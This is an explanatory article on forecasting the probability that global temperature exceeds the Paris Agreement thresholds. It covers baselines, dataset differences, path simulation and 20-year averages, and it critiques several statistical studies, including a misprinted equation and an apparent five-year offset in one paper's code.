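# Forecasting the probability of crossing a temperature threshold

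## What a threshold probability states

In climate forecasting, a threshold probability (technically, an exceedance probability) is the chance that a given measure of temperature will be above a given value in a given period. Forecasters apply it mostly to the two limits in the 2015 Paris Agreement, in which governments agreed to hold global warming well below 2 °C and to try to keep it to 1.5 °C, both measured from pre-industrial levels.

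A point forecast, the more familiar kind, gives a single date. *Global warming less than 1.5°C is already a thing of the past* (ten Brinke, 2026) reports two such forecasts published in 2026. One research group extrapolated the recent rate of warming and concluded that the world will cross 1.5 °C by 2028, and another used observations and model projections to arrive at 2029. The two dates alone don't show whether a crossing as late as 2035 is nearly impossible or fairly likely. A threshold probability supplies that information by giving the chance of a yes-or-no event, such as "the average for 2026 is above 1.5 °C".

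Most of the difficulty lies in defining the event. The Paris Agreement does not specify which years count as pre-industrial, which temperature counts as the global average, or how long warming must persist. Thorne, Nicklas and colleagues (2026) review these gaps in *How well can we quantify when 1.5°C of global warming has been …* and conclude that knowing whether the world has reached a given level of warming is an "inherently probabilistic" problem, even for past years.

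### Anomalies and baselines

Published global temperatures are nearly always anomalies, meaning differences from the average of a reference period, which climate scientists call the baseline. The global average air temperature in August 2026 was 16.96 °C, or 0.85 °C above the 1991–2020 average for August, according to EU Space's *August 2026 has been the warmest August on record globally* (2026). No month since 1940 had had a higher absolute temperature; the previous high was 16.95 °C in July 2023, according to a chart in the Copernicus Climate Change Service's *August 2026 was the warmest month ever recorded globally* (2026). November 2026 then set the record for the largest anomaly, although November is always a much cooler month globally. Anomalies remove the seasonal cycle, so a warm November can be compared with a warm August.

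An anomaly means little without its baseline. *Breaching 1.5°C*, a paper in which Vera-Valdés and Kvist (2024) argue for reporting probabilities, has a companion data notebook, *Global Temperature Anomalies* (2026), which converts four well-known datasets to the baseline 1850–1900. For November 2025 the conversion looks like this:

| Dataset | As published (°C) | Relative to 1850–1900 (°C) |
|---|---|---|
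| HadCRUT5 (UK Met Office and University of East Anglia) | 1.07 | 1.43 |
| GISTEMP (NASA) | 1.22 | 1.49 |
| NOAAGlobalTemp (US weather and ocean agency) | 0.92 | 1.39 |
| Berkeley Earth | 1.22 | 1.49 |

The published figures differ by 0.30 °C, but converting them to a common reference period reduces the difference to 0.10 °C, so most of the apparent disagreement came from using different reference periods. Vera-Valdés and Kvist worry that a sceptic who reads that the world has passed 1.5 °C might download HadCRUT5, which uses a 1961–1990 baseline, find no month above 1.5 °C, and conclude that the headline was exaggerated.

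The conversion to an 1850–1900 baseline is also uncertain. GISTEMP begins in 1880, so the notebook measures it against 1880–1899 and then adds 0.038 °C to account for the missing decades. RealClimate's *1.5ºC and all that* (2025), a post on a blog by climate scientists, instead subtracts 0.028 °C in one year and 0.01 °C in the next. Subtraction looks right because, in the average of the long records, 1880–1900 was slightly cooler than 1850–1900 as a whole. It would lower the GISTEMP figure in the table to about 1.44 °C.

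The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses 1850–1900 to approximate the pre-industrial climate because usable global measurements start then, although industry was already well under way. It estimates that the world warmed by 0.1 °C between 1750 and 1850–1900, with a range from −0.1 to 0.3 °C. Thorne and colleagues expect an earlier baseline to add about 0.1 °C to estimated warming and more than that to the uncertainty, and they recommend keeping 1850–1900 for now.

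Revisions to older temperature data also move the threshold relative to the present climate. Between its 2018 and 2021 reports, the IPCC raised its estimate of the warming up to the modern period from 0.87 to 0.94 °C (*Figure Cross-Chapter Box CLIMATE.2*). This reduced the distance left to 1.5 °C from 0.63 to 0.56 °C and raised the probability of crossing it, although the present climate had not changed. The revision did not bring harm from warming any closer, because researchers tie impacts to modern temperatures. The impacts once assigned to 1.5 °C are now assigned to 1.57 °C.

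### From a best estimate to a probability

In July 2026 a strong El Niño was building. El Niño is a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific that raises global temperature for a year or so. *State of the climate* (Hausfather, 2026), a quarterly analysis for the climate news site Carbon Brief, combined January to June temperatures with El Niño forecasts and estimated that 2026 would be 1.51 °C above the pre-industrial level, with a 90% range of 1.45 to 1.57 °C. The 1.51 °C figure is a point forecast. The range describes part of the predictive distribution, which assigns probabilities to all the temperatures the forecast allows.

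Write T for the 2026 temperature and F(c) for the probability that T is at or below some value c. Statisticians call F the cumulative distribution function. T has to be either above c or not, so

P(T > c) = 1 − F(c).

A centre and a range do not fully determine F, so one also has to assume a shape. If the shape is a normal (bell-shaped) curve, a 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations to either side of the centre. Here that distance is 0.06 °C, so the standard deviation is 0.06 / 1.645 = 0.0365 °C. The threshold of 1.50 °C is 0.01 °C, or 0.27 standard deviations, below the centre, and 61% of the curve lies above it. The record to beat was 2024, at 1.52 °C in Carbon Brief's figures. That is 0.01 °C above the centre, so the chance of a new record is 39%.

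Hausfather published 63% and 35%. Rounding alone could explain why the normal curve gives different odds. A centre of 1.5115 °C, a half-range of 0.057 °C and a 2024 value of 1.5245 °C would all round to the published numbers, and they give 63% and 35%. The real distribution may also be lopsided, which the published figures cannot rule out. For the 2027 forecast, with a centre of 1.71 °C and a 90% range of 1.49 to 1.93 °C, the normal curve gives 94% for a year above 1.5 °C and 92% for a year above 2024's value, exactly as published.

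A small error in the centre matters much more for the 2026 forecast than for the 2027 one. Raising the 2026 centre by 0.01 °C increases the probability of passing 1.5 °C from 61% to 71%, and lowering it by 0.01 °C reduces the probability to 50%. The same shift changes the 2027 probability by less than one percentage point. A probability is most sensitive to such shifts when the centre is close to the threshold and the distribution is narrow, as in the 2026 forecast.

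### What a hundredth of a degree depends on

Choices about the data easily shift a temperature figure by several hundredths of a degree, which matters when each hundredth moves the probability by ten points. Modern datasets agree best in recent decades, so researchers often align them over 1981–2010 and then add a fixed amount, the offset, for the warming between 1850–1900 and 1981–2010. Hausfather's November edition of *State of the climate* (2026) uses an offset of 0.67 °C. The IPCC's value in 2021 was 0.69 °C, and RealClimate calculates that a similar method with current datasets gives 0.73 °C.

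If the July forecast was based on the same 0.67 °C, using the IPCC's offset would raise its centre to 1.53 °C and the chance of a year above 1.5 °C from 61% to 79%. The newest offset would put the centre at 1.57 °C and the chance at 97%. The thermometer readings would not change. RealClimate regards such small shifts around the threshold as scientifically meaningless, which is surely right for the state of the planet, but a threshold probability magnifies them.

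One remedy is to include uncertainty about past temperatures in the forecast. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations weather agency, put 2024 at 1.55 °C, with a 90% uncertainty range of about ±0.13 °C. Assuming a normal distribution, there is a 74% chance that 2024 was above 1.5 °C. Adding an uncertainty of that size to the July forecast for 2026, and treating the two errors as independent, increases the standard deviation from 0.036 to 0.087 °C and lowers the chance of exceeding 1.5 °C from 61% to 55%. The new result is also less sensitive to small changes, with a shift of 0.01 °C moving it by about five percentage points.

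Unlike the chance of crossing a threshold, the chance of a record year doesn't change with the offset, because a new offset raises 2024 and 2026 equally. It does depend on the dataset. Hausfather ran the July projection separately on six datasets, and the chance that 2026 would beat 2024 was 66% in Berkeley Earth, 65% in GISTEMP, 35% in HadCRUT5, 24% in NOAA's data, 13% in ERA5 and 9% in JRA-3Q. The results differ mainly because 2024 was more exceptional in some datasets than in others. It was especially warm in ERA5 (European) and JRA-3Q (Japanese), so 2026 would have to be warmer to beat it.

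Both are reanalyses, which run a weather model over past observations to fill in a complete picture of the globe. A Copernicus scientist explains in *How to think about a looming climate threshold* that ERA5 uses air temperature over the oceans, while most other datasets use water temperature, which generally varies more slowly. The choice also affects estimates of long-term warming. In climate models, the air over the sea warms 2 to 12% more than the water, but the few global observations suggest, if anything, the reverse. Thorne and colleagues follow the IPCC in leaving the matter unresolved and widening the uncertainty by 10% of the warming in each direction.

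By early November, most of the year's data was in, but the odds of a record differed more between datasets than before. Hausfather's estimates ranged from 97% in Berkeley Earth to less than 20% in ERA5. This is expected, because each distribution narrows as fewer months remain, so a fixed difference between datasets has a larger effect on the odds. A year can also be very likely to exceed a threshold without being likely to set a record. The odds of a record were lowest in ERA5, but on 6 November Copernicus, which publishes ERA5, called it virtually certain that 2026 would exceed 1.5 °C, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported.

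### One set of paths, several answers

The formula 1 − F(c) requires the distribution of a single quantity, such as the temperature of one year. For events that involve several years, simulation is easier. A forecaster generates many possible future temperature sequences, called paths, and calculates the share in which the event occurs. Vera-Valdés and Kvist define the probability of breaching a Paris limit as the share of simulated paths that breach it. For a single quantity, this share approaches 1 − F(c) as the number of paths grows.

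What counts as a breach has to come first. Here are five invented paths, each covering five years, in °C above 1850–1900:

| Path | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Five-year mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.38 | 1.42 | 1.53 | 1.47 | 1.45 | 1.450 |
| B | 1.44 | 1.55 | 1.62 | 1.52 | 1.57 | 1.540 |
| C | 1.35 | 1.40 | 1.46 | 1.43 | 1.48 | 1.424 |
| D | 1.41 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.46 | 1.53 | 1.494 |
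| E | 1.46 | 1.53 | 1.66 | 1.55 | 1.60 | 1.560 |

The probability of exceeding 1.5 °C depends on which years are counted and whether they are averaged. It is 0% for year 1, because no path starts above 1.5 °C, and 60% for year 5, when paths B, D and E are above it. The probability that the five-year mean exceeds 1.5 °C is 40% (paths B and E), and the probability that at least one year does is 80% (every path except C). All four figures are correct, and any of them could appear in a headline as "the chance of passing 1.5 °C".

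The warmest of five years is never cooler than their mean, so the probability that at least one year exceeds a threshold is always at least as high as the probability that the five-year mean does. For example, WMO's *New report suggests more global temperature records ahead* (May 2026) gives a 91% chance that at least one year in 2026–2030 exceeds 1.5 °C and a 75% chance that the five-year mean does.

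The table also shows why forecasters keep whole paths instead of working from yearly probabilities. In 80% of the paths, at least one year is above 1.5 °C. The yearly shares above 1.5 °C are 0, 40, 80, 40 and 60%. Treating the years as independent and multiplying the chances of staying below (1 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.029) would give a 97% chance of at least one year above. This estimate is too high because a path that runs warm tends to stay warm, so warm years cluster in the same paths.

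Path D has a mean of 1.494 °C, so an offset larger by 0.01 °C would put it above the threshold and raise the probability from 40% to 60%. The five-year mean averaged over all five paths is 1.49 °C, and a forecaster who published only that number would seem to be predicting that the threshold won't be crossed.

### Twenty-year averages and their missing decade

Most climate scientists judge the Paris limits by an average over about 20 years rather than by any of those events. That is long enough to smooth out El Niño and other internal variability, the changes that the climate system produces by itself. *Understanding the 1.5°C global warming level* (2026), a POST briefing for the UK Parliament, treats a single month above 1.5 °C as a reflection of weather and short-term variability, a single year as an early signal, a five-year average as increasing evidence of sustained warming, and a 20-year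 average as reaching the Paris threshold.

The IPCC dates a 20-year average to the midpoint of the period. This is the natural choice when temperatures rise steadily, because the average then equals the temperature at the midpoint. However, half of the data for today's value lies in the future. *Approaching 1.5°C* (Betts, Belcher and colleagues, 2023) shows that the world passed 1.0 °C by this measure in 2011, but observations alone could not establish that until 2021.

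Dating the average to its last year removes the need for future data but makes every crossing come ten years later than dating it to the midpoint. At the current rate of human-caused warming, about 0.27 °C per decade, the world would already be near 1.8 °C when the average of the past 20 years reached 1.5 °C. In Betts and colleagues' figures for 2022, the average of the preceding 20 years was 1.03 °C, while measures of current warming were around 1.25 °C. Vera-Valdés and Kvist note the same effect on probabilities, where switching from the midpoint to the last month of the window makes every date in the forecast exactly ten years later.

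Betts and colleagues propose filling the missing half with a forecast. For the end of 2024 the measure would be

W(2024) = ½ × (mean of 2015–2024) + ½ × (mean of 2025–2034).

The observed half averaged 1.24 °C. For W to have reached 1.5 °C by the end of 2024, the next ten years would have to average 1.76 °C. Thorne and colleagues combine several methods and estimate long-term warming at the end of 2024 at 1.40 °C, with a range of 1.23 to 1.58 °C. In this formula, their central estimate corresponds to an average of about 1.56 °C over those ten years. If their range is treated as the 90% range of a normal distribution, the chance that the world had already crossed 1.5 °C is roughly 17%. The uncertainty comes partly from old measurements and partly from the unknown temperatures of future years.

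Current warming can be measured more simply, for example by the end point of a trend line through the past 30 years. Betts and colleagues reject such measures for this purpose because the IPCC's projections use 20-year averages, and measuring the present differently could make 1.5 °C seem to arrive early or late for no physical reason. Their own measure uses a forecast for its second half, so any errors in that forecast affect the result. For 2022 it came to 1.31 °C with the WMO's forecast and to between 1.23 and 1.25 °C with UK projections. The assumed emissions changed the UK result by only 0.02 °C, since ten years is too short for emission cuts to have much effect.

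A single year's temperature is still evidence about the 20-year average. Bevacqua, Schleussner and Zscheischler (2025), in *A year above 1.5 °C signals that Earth is most probably within …*, find that without very stringent emission cuts, the first year above 1.5 °C falls within the first 20-year period that averages 1.5 °C. If 2024 was that year, the period is 2024–2043 at the latest, with a midpoint of about 2034.

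### The month above 2 °C

November 2026 illustrates the difference between one month's temperature and long-term warming. The month averaged 2.05 °C above 1850–1900 in ERA5, the first of the 1,043 months since 1940 to reach 2 °C (Hausfather, 2026, *The first month above 2C*). The previous record was 1.77 °C, in December 2023. Fifteen days were above 2 °C, and *Global Temperatures Surpass 2 Degrees Above Pre-Industrial Levels for First Consecutive Week* (Baddour, 2026) had already reported the first full week above that level.

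Long-term warming was about 1.4 to 1.5 °C in November 2026, and most of the rest of that month's warming came from an El Niño on course to be the strongest in the instrumental record. The peak months of earlier large El Niños were 0.35 to 0.45 °C above the trend, while November 2026 was 0.59 °C above it. Whether the month passed 2 °C at all depends on the dataset. Datasets have recently differed by as much as 0.1 °C, twice the margin by which November passed 2 °C, and Hausfather expects that some of the others may not show any month above 2 °C. Monthly figures also depend on whether the offset from a modern baseline is the same all year or specific to each month, a choice that RealClimate estimates can change a month's figure by up to 0.08 °C.

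The first month above a threshold helps indicate when the 20-year average will cross it. The first month above 1.0 °C was March 1990, and the average reached that level 21 years later, in 2011. The first month above 1.5 °C was January 2016, and Hausfather expects the average to get there between 2026 and 2029 if recent trends continue. The interval is shorter because, when warming is faster, the average takes less time to reach the level of a spike of a given size. The same extrapolation puts the average at 2 °C between 2043 and 2047, though over two decades the outcome depends heavily on emissions.

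In May 2026 the WMO put the chance of any single year in 2026–2030 exceeding 2 °C at under 1%. November's temperature does not count against that forecast, because the forecast concerned calendar years. In early December Hausfather put 2026 as a whole at around 1.6 °C in ERA5.

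## Simulating future temperatures with a statistical model and counting the paths

Simulating temperature paths that behave like the real climate is harder than counting how many cross the threshold. The simplest method is to fit a statistical model to past temperatures and use it to simulate future ones. Vera-Valdés and Kvist did this and published their code, so readers can trace a probability from the thermometer record to the final percentage and find a few mistakes along the way. Their paper exists in several versions, all dated December 2024. In the revised version on the project website, the chance that long-term warming is above 1.5 °C reaches 99% in November 2040, compared with February 2042 in an earlier version.

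### What goes into one path

Past temperatures are uncertain too, so the HadCRUT5 temperature record comes in 200 versions, each a plausible history given the measurement errors. Vera-Valdés and Kvist fit their model separately to each version, using monthly data up to September 2024. The model is the sum of a trend, the effect of El Niño and an error term.

They try three shapes for the trend. With y for the temperature in month t, these are

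- linear: y = β₀ + β₁t + γ·ONI + ε
- quadratic: y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂t² + γ·ONI + ε
- broken: y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂·I(t > t₀) + γ·ONI + ε

ONI is the Oceanic Niño Index, which measures how much warmer or cooler than normal the tropical Pacific is (+0.5 or more means El Niño, −0.5 or less means La Niña). I(t > t₀) equals 0 up to the break month t₀ and 1 afterwards, and ε is the variation that the other terms don't explain.

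A more flexible curve always fits the past at least as well, so the choice of trend needs a penalty for flexibility. The paper uses two standard scores, AIC = 2k − 2 ln L and BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L, where k is the number of parameters, n the number of months and L the likelihood of the data under the model. A lower score is better. For version 10 of the record, the worked example, the AIC is −5,613 for the linear trend, −6,551 for the quadratic and −6,627 for the broken one, with the break in August 1976. The broken trend scores best in 190 of the 200 versions and the quadratic in the other ten.

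The broken-trend equation, as printed, is wrong. Read literally, it makes the temperature jump once in 1976 and then carry on rising at the old rate. The output of the code shows something more sensible. For NASA's GISTEMP record, Vera-Valdés and Kvist's notebook gives β₀ = −0.10845, β₁ = 0.00031018, β₂ = 0.00140076 and γ = 0.08025, with the break at month 1,156 (April 1976). September 2024 is month 1,737, and the index then stood at −0.22. The printed equation gives

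−0.108 + 0.539 + 0.001 − 0.018 = 0.41 °C,

but the fitted value in the output is 1.2265 °C. Multiplying β₂ by the 581 months since the break, instead of by 1, gives

−0.108 + 0.539 + 0.814 − 0.018 = 1.227 °C.

So the slope changes in 1976, from 0.037 to 0.205 °C per decade. The misprint doesn't affect the published results, which come from the code, but anyone rebuilding the model from the paper would simulate future temperatures that are much too low.

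Nobody can forecast El Niño decades ahead, so the method simulates plausible sequences with a Markov-switching model, in which the Pacific is always in one of seven states. The states are labelled from very strong El Niño to very strong La Niña. Each has its own average index value and spread, and each month the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one. Seven states were preferred to five because the AIC falls from 2,342 with five to 1,394 with seven.

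Vera-Valdés and Kvist's own notebook for the NOAA data does not support that preference. In it, they fit seven states to what appears to be almost the same index series and get an AIC of 2,418, which is worse than the five-state score. Only one of the seven states has an average above +0.5, and one of the other six has zero probability of being entered, so no simulated path visits it. Fitting routines for such models can settle on different solutions, which probably happened here.

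The El Niño model has little effect on forecasts of long-term warming. A γ of 0.08 means that an index of +2, a very strong El Niño, adds 0.16 °C to that month's temperature. Over 20 years the warm and cool phases largely cancel. Even an index that averaged +0.2 for the whole period would add only 0.016 °C and bring a crossing forward by about nine months. A poor El Niño model would cause larger errors in forecasts for single years.

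### The long memory of the error term

The error term has long memory, meaning that a warm month's influence fades slowly, roughly as a power of the time elapsed. In an ordinary short-memory model, the influence fades much faster because it shrinks by a constant factor each month. If 70% carries over from one month to the next, 1.4% remains after a year. The idea of long memory comes from the hydrologist Harold Hurst's work on the Nile, where years of high water tended to follow one another. Vera-Valdés and Kvist estimate the strength of the memory separately for each version of the record.

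This term makes the simulated paths cross the threshold earlier. The fitted GISTEMP line, when extended, does not reach 1.5 °C until early 2037, but half of the simulated paths have a 20-year mean above 1.5 °C by May 2032, when the line is at 1.40 °C. El Niño cannot explain the 0.10 °C difference, because the index would have to average more than +1.2 for two decades. A little of the difference comes from the measured months of 2022–2024 that still fall within the 20 years, but most of it must come from the memory term. From December 2023 to September 2024, temperatures averaged 0.22 °C above the fitted values, even after the adjustment for El Niño, and the model spreads that warmth over the following decades. When half of the paths pass 2 °C, in March 2058, they are still about 0.07 °C above the line.

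It is reasonable for a hot 2024 to raise the forecast for 2058 if the heat came from a lasting change. Vera-Valdés and Kvist mention two proposed causes that might last, reduced cloud cover and new rules on shipping fuel. If the heat was a passing fluctuation, the memory term unjustifiably brings the forecast crossing forward by several years. The statistics of the past record cannot show which it was.

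### From 1,000 paths to a date

The code simulates five El Niño sequences for each of the 200 versions, which gives 1,000 paths. It joins each path to the measured temperatures and computes a 240-month mean for every month, using the midpoint convention: the 119 months before it, the month itself and the 120 months after. The probability for a month is the share of paths whose mean for that month is at or above the threshold.

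Strictly, that is the share of paths above the threshold in that month, which can be lower than the share that have crossed it by then, because a path that rises above 1.5 °C and later falls back below it is no longer counted. With a 20-year mean and a steady upward trend, few paths fall back, so the two shares are nearly equal. They would differ more if warming levelled off close to the threshold.

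The revised version gives these dates for HadCRUT5. The last column is a correction.

| Threshold | Share of paths above | 20-year mean | 30-year mean, as published | 30-year mean, 60 months earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 1% | October 2024 | September 2030 | September 2025 |
| 1.5 °C | 50% | June 2030 | July 2035 | July 2030 |
| 1.5 °C | 99% | November 2040 | July 2045 | July 2040 |
| 2 °C | 1% | June 2042 | March 2047 | March 2042 |
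| 2 °C | 50% | August 2055 | July 2060 | July 2055 |
| 2 °C | 99% | October 2067 | June 2072 | June 2067 |

Vera-Valdés and Kvist report that a 30-year mean delays the crossing by about five years, but this delay looks like a programming error. In the notebooks for GISTEMP and NOAA, the code computes the 30-year results from a series that starts 60 months earlier, then looks up their dates in the list made for the 20-year results. Every 30-year date therefore comes out exactly five years late. The HadCRUT5 dates have the same gap, and moving the 30-year dates back by 60 months brings all of them to within four months of the 20-year dates, except the 1% date for 1.5 °C, which is still 11 months later. The paper attributes the delay to the longer wait for data, but that wait affects when one can confirm a crossing and should hardly affect the midpoint date while temperatures rise steadily.

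The earlier version listed the first month with a probability "above 0%", and the revised version uses 1% instead. This is an improvement because a single path in 1,000 is enough to lift the probability above zero, so running more paths can only make the "above 0%" date earlier. For 2 °C, that date was November 2033, more than eight years before the 1% date.

The choice of temperature record matters far more than the length of the average:

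| Record | 50% of paths above 1.5 °C | 99% of paths above 1.5 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Earth | June 2028 | January 2036 |
| HadCRUT5 | June 2030 | November 2040 |
| GISTEMP | May 2032 | October 2041 |
| NOAAGlobalTemp | November 2035 | October 2044 |

The Berkeley Earth dates come from the earlier version of Vera-Valdés and Kvist's paper, and the others come from the revised paper and its notebooks. The earliest and latest 50% dates are more than seven years apart, partly because of the baseline. The GISTEMP notebook has no adjustment for the decades before 1880. Adding the 0.038 °C from Vera-Valdés and Kvist's later data notebook, *Global Temperature Anomalies*, would move the GISTEMP date to about the middle of 2030, the same as the HadCRUT5 date. Subtracting RealClimate's 0.028 °C would move it to late 2033.

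The NOAA result also departs from the paper's own rule. It uses the broken trend so that all four results are comparable, although both scores favour the quadratic trend for that record. At the end of the NOAA record, the fitted quadratic rises by 0.207 °C per decade, about the same slope as the broken trend for GISTEMP, and its slope increases by 0.017 °C per decade every decade. The choice of trend therefore matters more for 2 °C than for 1.5 °C.

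### The error from counting a limited number of paths

A share of 1,000 random paths is itself an estimate. If the paths are independent and the true probability is p, the standard error of the share is

√(p(1 − p)/N),

where N is the number of paths. For N = 1,000 this comes to 1.6 percentage points at 50%, and 0.3 points at 1% or 99%.

Sampling error shifts the dates more near 99% than near 50%, even though the error in the share is smaller there. Around the 50% date, the share rises by roughly a point a month, so an error of 1.6 points shifts the date by only a month or two. Near 99% the curve is almost flat, and an error of 0.3 points can shift the date by half a year or more. Chance could therefore explain much of the difference between November 2040 and February 2042 in the two versions. It can't explain why the 50% date for GISTEMP moved from June 2033 to May 2032, so something in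 the data or the simulation must have changed.

The HadCRUT5 paths are not independent, however. Five paths from the same version of the record share a baseline, a fitted trend and a memory parameter, and if one of them crosses early, the other four probably do too. With groups of five, the 1,000 paths are worth about

1,000 / (1 + 4ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two paths in a group. If ρ is 0.5, that is 333 paths and the standard error at 50% grows to 2.7 points. In the extreme case where all five always agree, only 200 paths count and the error is 3.5 points. One new El Niño sequence for each of 1,000 different records would be more informative than five for each of 200, but HadCRUT5 has only 200.

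More computing reduces only this error. All 200 versions cover the same climate history, including the same El Niños and the hot 2024, and every path uses the same assumptions about the future.

### What the extrapolation takes for granted

The simulated trend continues at its fitted slope, plus or minus the uncertainty in the coefficients, which is implausibly small. The covariances in the GISTEMP notebook imply a slope of 0.205 °C per decade with a standard error of 0.003. They come from the textbook formula σ²(X′X)⁻¹, which assumes that errors are unrelated from month to month, although the model treats them as closely related. The current rate of human-caused warming, about 0.27 °C per decade, is more than 20 standard errors higher. An underlying trend that steep would shorten the time between 1.5 and 2 °C from 24 years to about 19, but the simulations almost never include one.

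The model also allows a break in the past but none in the future. Very crudely, one break in the 145 years of GISTEMP would suggest a one-in-five chance of another by 2055. To justify simple trends, Vera-Valdés and Kvist cite the IPCC's judgement that clear climate trends will continue for at least the next 20 years. That period covers the 50% date for 1.5 °C, since a mean centred on June 2030 runs to June 2040, but none of the dates for 2 °C.

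The equations don't include emissions. This omission is fairly harmless for 1.5 °C, because emission cuts have little effect within ten years, but it is serious by 2055. The authors suggest reading their results as a scenario in which nobody acts to reduce emissions, but the trend since 1976 already reflects growing emissions, changing air pollution and whatever climate policy has achieved. They also conclude from the rising probabilities that action so far has been insufficient. That may well be true, but a model without emissions can't separate the effect of weak policy from that of cleaner air or a run of warm years.

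As a check, the model was refitted to data ending in November 2016, when the Paris Agreement entered into force. In the preprint, the refitted model's probability of crossing 1.5 °C does not reach 99% until 2051, and its probability of crossing 2 °C stays below 99% through the end of the forecast in 2083. The revised version puts the 99% date for 1.5 °C in the second half of the 2040s. Adding the data up to 2024 brought that date forward by about nine years in the preprint and by somewhat less in the revision.

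Vera-Valdés and Kvist interpret the shift as a sign of growing urgency, but it could equally mean that the 2016 model warmed too slowly. In the preprint, they note that recent high temperatures fall outside the refitted model's 99% prediction intervals, yet they judge its coverage adequate and treat the exercise as validation. In the revised version, they keep the favourable verdict but drop the remark about the misses. Hot months come in clusters, so several misses close together are weaker evidence against the model than the same number spread over decades. Still, we would expect misses on the hot side if the model's trend line were too shallow.

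The same chart includes projections from the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 °C. Recent temperatures lie above the projected range, and Vera-Valdés and Kvist conclude that the IPCC was probably too optimistic. The projections and observations are too different to support that conclusion. The IPCC curves assume that CO₂ emissions fall gradually to zero by 2055 and that the influence of other greenhouse gases stops growing after 2030. The world has not followed that path, though the difference in warming over so few years is small. The bigger problem is that the IPCC's range covers the smooth warming caused by people, while the observations are temperatures for single months. The peak months of large El Niños are so far above the trend that some would fall outside the range even if the projection were perfect. A fair test would compare the range with an estimate of human-caused warming, or add monthly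 variability to the range. Vera-Valdés and Kvist's own intervals do include monthly variability, and the hottest months fell outside those too.

### A statistical model with emissions in it

Bennedsen, Hillebrand and Koopman (2024), in *A Statistical Reduced Complexity Climate Model for Probabilistic Analyses and Projections*, keep the statistical approach but replace the trend line with a small amount of physics. Their model calculates temperature from emissions in three steps.

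The first step tracks the carbon in the atmosphere, which grows each year by that year's emissions minus what the land and the ocean absorb. Both absorb more when the air contains more CO₂ and less when the planet is warmer, so the model sets the uptake of each to b·C·exp(−c·T), where C is the carbon in the atmosphere, T is the temperature, and b and c are constants to estimate. The second step converts the carbon into radiative forcing, the extra energy the planet retains, in watts per square metre. Older models use different formulas for this conversion. Bennedsen and colleagues write a general formula that includes several of them as special cases and test which one the data support.

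In the third step, forcing F warms a surface layer (temperature T₁), which passes heat to the deep ocean (T₂):

H₁ · dT₁/dt = F − λT₁ − κ(T₁ − T₂)

H₂ · dT₂/dt = κ(T₁ − T₂)

H₁ and H₂ are the heat capacities of the two layers, λT₁ is the heat lost to space and κ sets how fast heat moves downwards. If forcing stopped rising, the surface would keep warming for a while as the deep ocean caught up, then settle at F/λ, whereas a trend line would continue upwards.

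Bennedsen and colleagues estimate all the constants together from data for 1959–2022, treating each observed series as a noisy measurement of a hidden true state. This separates three layers of uncertainty. The constants are uncertain because the record is short (parameter uncertainty). The real climate also departs a little from the equations every year, and those departures accumulate (state uncertainty). Finally, measured values temporarily depart from the underlying state (transitory uncertainty). A forecaster can add the layers one at a time to see how much each widens the spread. Which layers to include depends on the event being forecast. The transitory layer largely averages out of a 20-year mean, but omitting it from a single-year forecast would make the spread much too narrow.

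Even with the extra physics, the model has to stay simpler than the climate models the IPCC uses for similar work, because the data could not otherwise determine its constants. The physics also requires future emissions as an input, so each probability holds only for the emissions path assumed. Vera-Valdés and Kvist's probabilities also depend on an assumption about emissions, but it is implicit in the slope of the line.

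### Whether the trend has already changed

The slope itself depends on how closely the trend follows recent years. Reschenhofer (2025), in *The latest monthly highs suggest that the 1.5°C Paris Agreement threshold will …*, estimates the trend with a Hodrick–Prescott filter, a method economists use to smooth business data. It chooses the curve that minimises

(sum of squared distances from the data) + w × (sum of squared changes in slope).

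The larger the weight w, the closer the curve is to a straight line. Reschenhofer then extends each curve using its slope over the last five years. With HadCRUT5 data to December 2024, the extended curve crosses 1.5 °C in December 2027 for a weight of 10 million and in May 2031 for a weight of 250 million. For a weight of 2.5 billion, it does not cross in the near future. With GISTEMP data, which use a different baseline (1880–1930), the two smaller weights give similar dates of November 2027 and October 2031.

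The data don't determine the right weight. Reschenhofer trusts the two smaller weights more, because a stiff curve fits the latest years badly and those years matter most for the forecast. He also treats the memory in the temperatures as short enough to ignore in a long forecast, whereas in Vera-Valdés and Kvist's model memory shifts the crossing date by years. To some extent, the two approaches handle the same recent heat differently. A flexible trend bends upwards to follow it, while a rigid trend leaves it in the error term, where long memory makes it persist into the forecast.

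Reschenhofer makes a bolder claim in his title than these dates suggest, and he bases it on a simulation. He assumed that the trend crosses 1.5 °C in December 2027, generated 100,000 artificial temperature histories around that trend, and counted how often 2024 had at least eight months above 1.5 °C, as the real year did. This happened in less than 5% of the histories, so he infers that the crossing will probably come sooner.

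The inference is weaker than it looks because the 5% is the chance of such a hot 2024 given that crossing date, not the chance of that date given the heat. The simulation also treats El Niño as ordinary noise, so a year that began during one seems more unusual than it was. A similar test on annual averages gives a much less striking result, a 12% chance that the first single year above 1.5 °C comes in 2024 or earlier if the trend crosses in 2031.

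The 12 months to June 2024 were 0.26 °C warmer than the average of the preceding 36 months. A similar jump occurred in 1877–78, when 15 months exceeded their preceding average by 0.24 °C. Measurements from that time are poor, but a jump of this size does not necessarily mean that the trend has changed.

Reschenhofer acknowledges that all of these forecasts are void if the trend did change. He considers such structural breaks very rare and notes that they can be recognised only in retrospect. A year later, with data up to 2025, Reschenhofer (2026) concluded in *Remarks on the acceleration of global warming and the imminent breach …* that warming is accelerating and that a breach of 1.5 °C is imminent. He still advised caution about statistical significance, but added that this could change very soon if El Niño made 2026 and 2027 very warm.

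2026 has been very warm, but warmth from El Niño is poor evidence of a faster underlying trend. A test that doesn't fully remove this warmth could become significant because of El Niño rather than a faster trend. Reschenhofer tried to adjust for El Niño and for changes in the sun, but found it unclear how much the adjustments helped.

### The shape of the uncertainty in a crossing date

The time to a threshold is the remaining distance divided by the rate of warming, so an even spread of possible rates produces a lopsided spread of dates with a long late tail. From 1.5 °C, warming at 0.20 °C per decade reaches 2 °C in 25 years. At 0.25 °C per decade it takes 20 years, five fewer, but at 0.15 °C per decade it takes 33 years, eight more. Writing the result as "2050, plus or minus six years" would hide the late tail. If the range of possible rates extends to zero, some paths never cross and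 the average crossing date is undefined. The probability of having crossed by any given year is still defined, and so is the median date as long as more than half of the paths cross.

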